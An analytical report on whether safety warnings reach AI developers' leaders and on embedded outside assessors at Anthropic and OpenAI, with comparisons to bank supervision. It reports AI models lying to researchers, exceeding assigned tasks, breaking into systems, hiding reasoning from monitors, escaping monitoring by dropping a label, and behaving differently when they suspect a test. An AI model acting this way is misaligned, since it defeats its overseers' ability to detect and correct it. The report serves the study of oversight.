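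*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised concerns during testing, and that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

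The answer to all four questions is yes, because a channel existed, the results arrived before the launch, someone could stop the launch, and someone did. This case is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns at these companies.

Caution was relatively easy at the time, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so its customers already had something new. The company was also under intense scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Two days before the cancellation, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its most capable models.

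We also don't know how hard the decision was. OpenAI does not appear to have published what its Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone senior wanted to launch. If the testers persuaded a reluctant chief executive, the case is strong evidence that a warning can prevail over commercial interests. The evidence is much weaker if everybody agreed that the model was not good enough to sell, because a model that ignores instructions and deceives its users is also a bad product. A model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people would be a harder test.

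### Staff fears about unreleased models

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that such models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

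Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, which fits the power account. But this was a fear about future decisions, and Mills does not describe a particular warning that an executive heard and rejected. Several employees also thought executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks were. The executives might not be getting the facts, which better channels could fix, or they might be getting the facts and not be worried.

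An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. The delay is a concrete step, but there is no public account of whose warning led to it or whether the people who spoke to Mills thought it was enough.

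The sources also raised a third possibility, that testers never detect the problem. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the humans monitoring them a cover story. If a model can do this reliably, testers will have nothing to report, so better reporting channels and more conscientious executives would not help, and only technical research can provide a better test.

### The episodes compared

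The table gives the answers for each warning. Where one episode contained several warnings to different people, they have separate rows.

| Warning and recipient | Did a channel exist? | Did it arrive in time? | Could the recipient act? | Did action follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped safety approval in India, to OpenAI's directors (about 2022) | Yes, through management | No; an employee told a director afterwards | In law, yes | Unknown |
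| Executives' complaints about Altman, to the independent directors (2023) | Yes | Yes, after about a year's hesitation | In law, yes; in practice, not for long | Yes, but others reversed it |
| Leike's objections, to OpenAI's leaders (2024) | Yes | Yes, by his account | Yes | Too little, by his account; Altman promised more |
| Threat to departing employees' shares, to Altman (2023–2024) | Unknown | Disputed | Yes | Yes, after press reports |
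| Message board, to OpenAI's incident leaders (May–July 2026) | Unknown | No | Probably | No |
| Alert of June 27, to OpenAI's on-call staff (2026) | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No; they judged it unnecessary |
| Alert of July 5, to OpenAI's responders (2026) | Yes | Yes, but not what it meant | Yes | In part |
| Claude's break-ins, to Anthropic's staff (April–July 2026) | Weak: transcripts that nobody checked thoroughly | No | Yes | Yes, once they knew |
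| Test results on GPT-6.1 Astra, to OpenAI's management (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff fears, to executives at both companies (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Disputed |

Both accounts have some support, but for different kinds of warning. Technical warnings about agents in tests mostly got lost, were passed on without their significance, or were misjudged. Leike's objections and the complaints about Altman reached people who could act on them, but met opposition from people with competing interests. This difference is plausible because few people gain from ignoring a faulty server, while people have reason to fight over a chief executive's job or a product team's chips.

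The pattern may also reflect who reported each case. The companies investigated the test incidents themselves, and a company would usually rather admit to a bad process than to a bad motive. Anthropic wrote that it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faults in the system instead of culprits. This encourages staff to be frank, but investigators will tend to find missing channels and seldom find that someone overruled a warning. Most of what we know about the disputes of 2023 and 2024 comes from people who lost them and may have been too quick to see bad faith.

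The rows can't be used to estimate how often each kind of failure happens. Eight of the ten concern OpenAI alone, one concerns Anthropic, and one concerns both. OpenAI may have had more failures, but it has also published more about its worst one and received more press coverage and lawsuits. According to Mills, by September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done or tried to do something problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm, some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and many had not become public.

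Suppose a developer's staff send 100 serious warnings, and managers heed 80 and overrule 20. Heeded warnings are not very newsworthy, so perhaps 5% become public. An overruled warning may lead to a resignation, a leak or an accident, so perhaps half become public. The public then hears of four heeded warnings and ten overruled ones, and concludes that managers overrule about 71% of warnings when the true figure is 20%.

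The bias can also run the other way. A company can announce a cancelled launch and get credit for it, while the people who know about an overruled warning may have signed agreements not to talk. Warnings that never arrived are the hardest to count, because nobody has a reason to look for them unless something goes wrong. Anthropic's incidents would probably have stayed hidden for longer if Hugging Face had not noticed its intruder. To measure how often each failure happens, someone would also have to see ordinary warnings, including those staff sent in a quiet month and those they decided not to send.

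## Whether outside assessors provide an independent check

A few outsiders recently gained a chance to see ordinary warnings of this kind. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to its staff's.

Most outside assessors used to test only a nearly finished model, through a remote connection, shortly before its release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic provided. But in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding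 agent. Changing a single setting removed the label, so an agent could have worked unmonitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, and someone testing the model from outside would almost certainly have missed it.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require some redactions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed limiting redactions to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential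 to third parties. Under his proposal, a company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company's offer of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The table adds details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

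| Assessor | Scope and time | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six people, with ongoing access | Its own reports, after any redactions | No cash, but free use of AI models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Its own reports, after any redactions or delay | METR takes no cash from developers |
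| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Unknown |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | None; OpenAI pays for computing |
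| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work progresses | Unknown |

These arrangements are all voluntary, and no published term appears to stop either company from ending one early. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised on September 12. Transluce also describes its own pilot as "not comparable" to such access, and hopes for more in early 2027.

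### How much the assessors can see

An audit channel in Beer's sense needs a direct view of operations, independence from the people it checks, a way to report to someone who can act, and enough capacity. The new arrangements do best at providing a direct view, though OpenAI's do this less well than Anthropic's.

Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, which would be a serious weakness in an inspector. Transluce reduces this weakness by promising to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run, but the agreement's first phase covers only that run, so a problem in a smaller one could go unexamined.

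An earlier outside investigation at OpenAI shows how much such limits matter. After the break-in at Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits when they found gaps in what they had received. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

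Apollo Research's terms contain a more unusual limit. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but auditors often learn most from informal conversations, and the public may not hear what they learned unless OpenAI confirms it. Apollo can still use these conversations to decide what to investigate.

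Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may also say less when assessors are in the room, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. They recommend continuous access because a developer's systems change quickly and findings soon go out of date. Nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits so that companies have no time to prepare. A permanent team cannot make unannounced visits, but it can choose without notice which logs to inspect that day.

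### Whether the assessors are independent

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

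METR's staff could also compare the public version of that risk report with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which would also be true of 1.1. METR could not have made this criticism from the public version alone.

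*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and these can be worth a great deal. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

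The social ties are the most worrying of these. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The funding argument is weaker because it depends on a long chain of donors, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's public criticism also counts against Gyges's claim that the organisation was "never" meaningfully independent. Friendship could still influence an assessor less visibly, for instance by making "plausible" seem fairer than "likely", and outsiders can't check for this unless they can see the evidence.

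OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but it could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety, so its work looks more like contract research for System 1 than an audit.

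AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter standard. It calls for assessors to have no other significant business with the developer, keep their funding even if they reach unwelcome conclusions, and get the same access as highly privileged employees. The signatories include the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. Transluce's pilot does not meet the access condition, which suggests that assessors have limited bargaining power even when they know what to ask for.

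### Who receives the findings

An outside assessor can be a company's System 3*, since Beer's definition doesn't require auditors to be employees. Whether the same assessor also serves the sector depends on who receives the findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most substantial report so far from inside a developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

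METR was free to publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible and arguably concerns safety, because describing how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

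Anthropic's managers can read everything, while the public gets only the conclusions. As an audit channel, the arrangement serves the company much better than the sector. The same is true of Transluce's pilot, whose complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee oversees OpenAI's managers, so Transluce's role will be close to internal audit. Under the published terms, no regulator routinely receives an unredacted report.

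METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to a System 3* for the sector. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report and then published a joint one. Because METR looked at all four, it could see, for example, that some tracked their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others. But the companies approved which private information METR could disclose, and the sector in effect had no System 3 above them that would receive the audit and have to respond to it.

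Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors should be able to take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body if the company's board fails to deal with them. They acknowledge that developers may refuse this while the arrangements remain voluntary.

### Authority and capacity

During the March exercise at Anthropic, METR discovered that the company was not monitoring subagents, which are helpers that an AI agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed the fault in less than 24 hours, although METR's report described no formal way to take the matter further if the company had refused. But fixing a bug takes little effort and disrupts nobody's plans. A recommendation to postpone a profitable model would be a much harder test of whether a developer heeds its assessors, and no embedded assessor is publicly known to have made such a recommendation.

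Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if it has little influence on decisions. Transluce has a promising arrangement because it can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and, if necessary, directly to the board committee. For Anthropic, Charnock and colleagues suggest making the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) accountable for the company's response and taking serious concerns to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Findings about the RSO's own decisions should probably go straight to the Trust. Charnock and colleagues also want each developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and why it declined the others. After a year or two, that record would give outsiders a good idea of whether the assessments change anything.

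Capacity is the outside assessors' weakest point. METR's study of research acceleration took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews at a company with thousands of employees, so it spoke to fewer than one in a hundred of them. That can be enough for one well-defined question, but it would not be enough to follow every training run, check the monitoring and read the incident reports as well.

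METR told journalists that it had about 35 employees, according to Gyges. If so, the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. OpenAI also intends to conduct two assessments with METR. The US nuclear regulator manages with as few as two resident inspectors at a power plant, but they have detailed rules to check against and the support of a large agency. Assessors embedded at AI developers still have to work out what good practice is.

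### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei defended embedded evaluators by pointing to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The comparison is fair with respect to where evaluators work and their daily contact with staff.

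Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can order a bank to stop unsafe practices. A bank cannot remove its examiners, but as Gyges points out, Anthropic could remove METR's staff if it disliked their work. METR's one advantage is that it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners must normally keep theirs confidential. METR's influence therefore depends on publicity, and every redaction reduces that influence.

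Bank examiners have become too close to the banks despite their legal powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that its supervisors were too deferential to banks, which made them less forceful in finding problems and following up on them.

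*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measured leniency by comparing federal and state supervisors' ratings of the same US banks. By law, the two take turns examining certain banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The researchers linked the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to having fewer resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

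This makes METR's small staff look more worrying, and future jobs perhaps less so, though the study did not examine friendships. It also suggests a test in which two assessors take turns examining the same part of a developer's work. A large difference in their findings would expose the more lenient one. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different subject, so nobody can compare them this way.

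US law also makes some senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised, and a contract with an AI developer could easily include the same rule. Charnock et al. suggest rotating assessors, or having colleagues who do not work at the developer review the assessors' findings. Rotation takes a lot of time when each new assessor needs weeks to learn the company's systems, so outside review seems the better choice for now.

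The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that assessors can have access and power and still not get problems fixed. The bank's Federal Reserve supervisors had information, legal authority and a direct route to management. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve admitted that they had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

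### When a model recognizes the test

An assessor can be honest, powerful and well staffed and still learn little if the model behaves differently under examination. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves better in anything that looks like a test, the test is a poor transducer, because the score no longer represents how the model behaves in ordinary use.

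Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. An assessor who runs 1,000 tests that the model doesn't suspect is almost certain to see some misbehaviour. If the model suspects 96% of the tests, only 40 are informative, and the chance of seeing any misbehaviour falls to 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The assessor might then report in good faith that they ran 1,000 tests and found no problem.

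This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave as it would have anyway, and a model that also suspects tests during ordinary work might behave well there too. The 96% figure measures suspicion rather than deception, but an auditor cannot assume the suspicion is harmless, and training can increase it. Charnock and colleagues cite an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

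Outside assessors who only run more tests of the same kind will share the company's blind spot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of evaluation as one reason testing a finished model is insufficient. Assessors with access to the company's operations can compare checkpoints to see whether suspicious behaviour rose during training and then vanished, which might mean that the model had improved or that it had learned to hide the behaviour. They can also read records of what the model did during real work, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

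In the bakery chain, an inspector whom every shop manager recognizes would learn more from the fridge's automatic temperature record than from another visit. The record is useful only if the manager can't edit it. METR argued in October that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their critical security systems. Assessors therefore need to audit the logs of the models' behaviour as well as the models.

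### Auditors by the end of the year

More outside checks are planned. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

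Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their embedded assessors to the accord, so the deadline may change little for them, but it could matter more at the other four companies. Oddly, minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the companies must have their auditors. The auditors can use that month to learn how a company works, but until the standards exist they will have no common basis for deciding whether its controls are good enough. "Auditor" could also mean anything from a team like METR's to a firm that checks whether the paperwork is complete.

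Since the accord is voluntary, a company that dislikes its auditor could presumably leave. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and to have a third party audit them every year for compliance with the law. These developers cannot opt out of the audit, but they still hire the auditor and could look for a lenient one.
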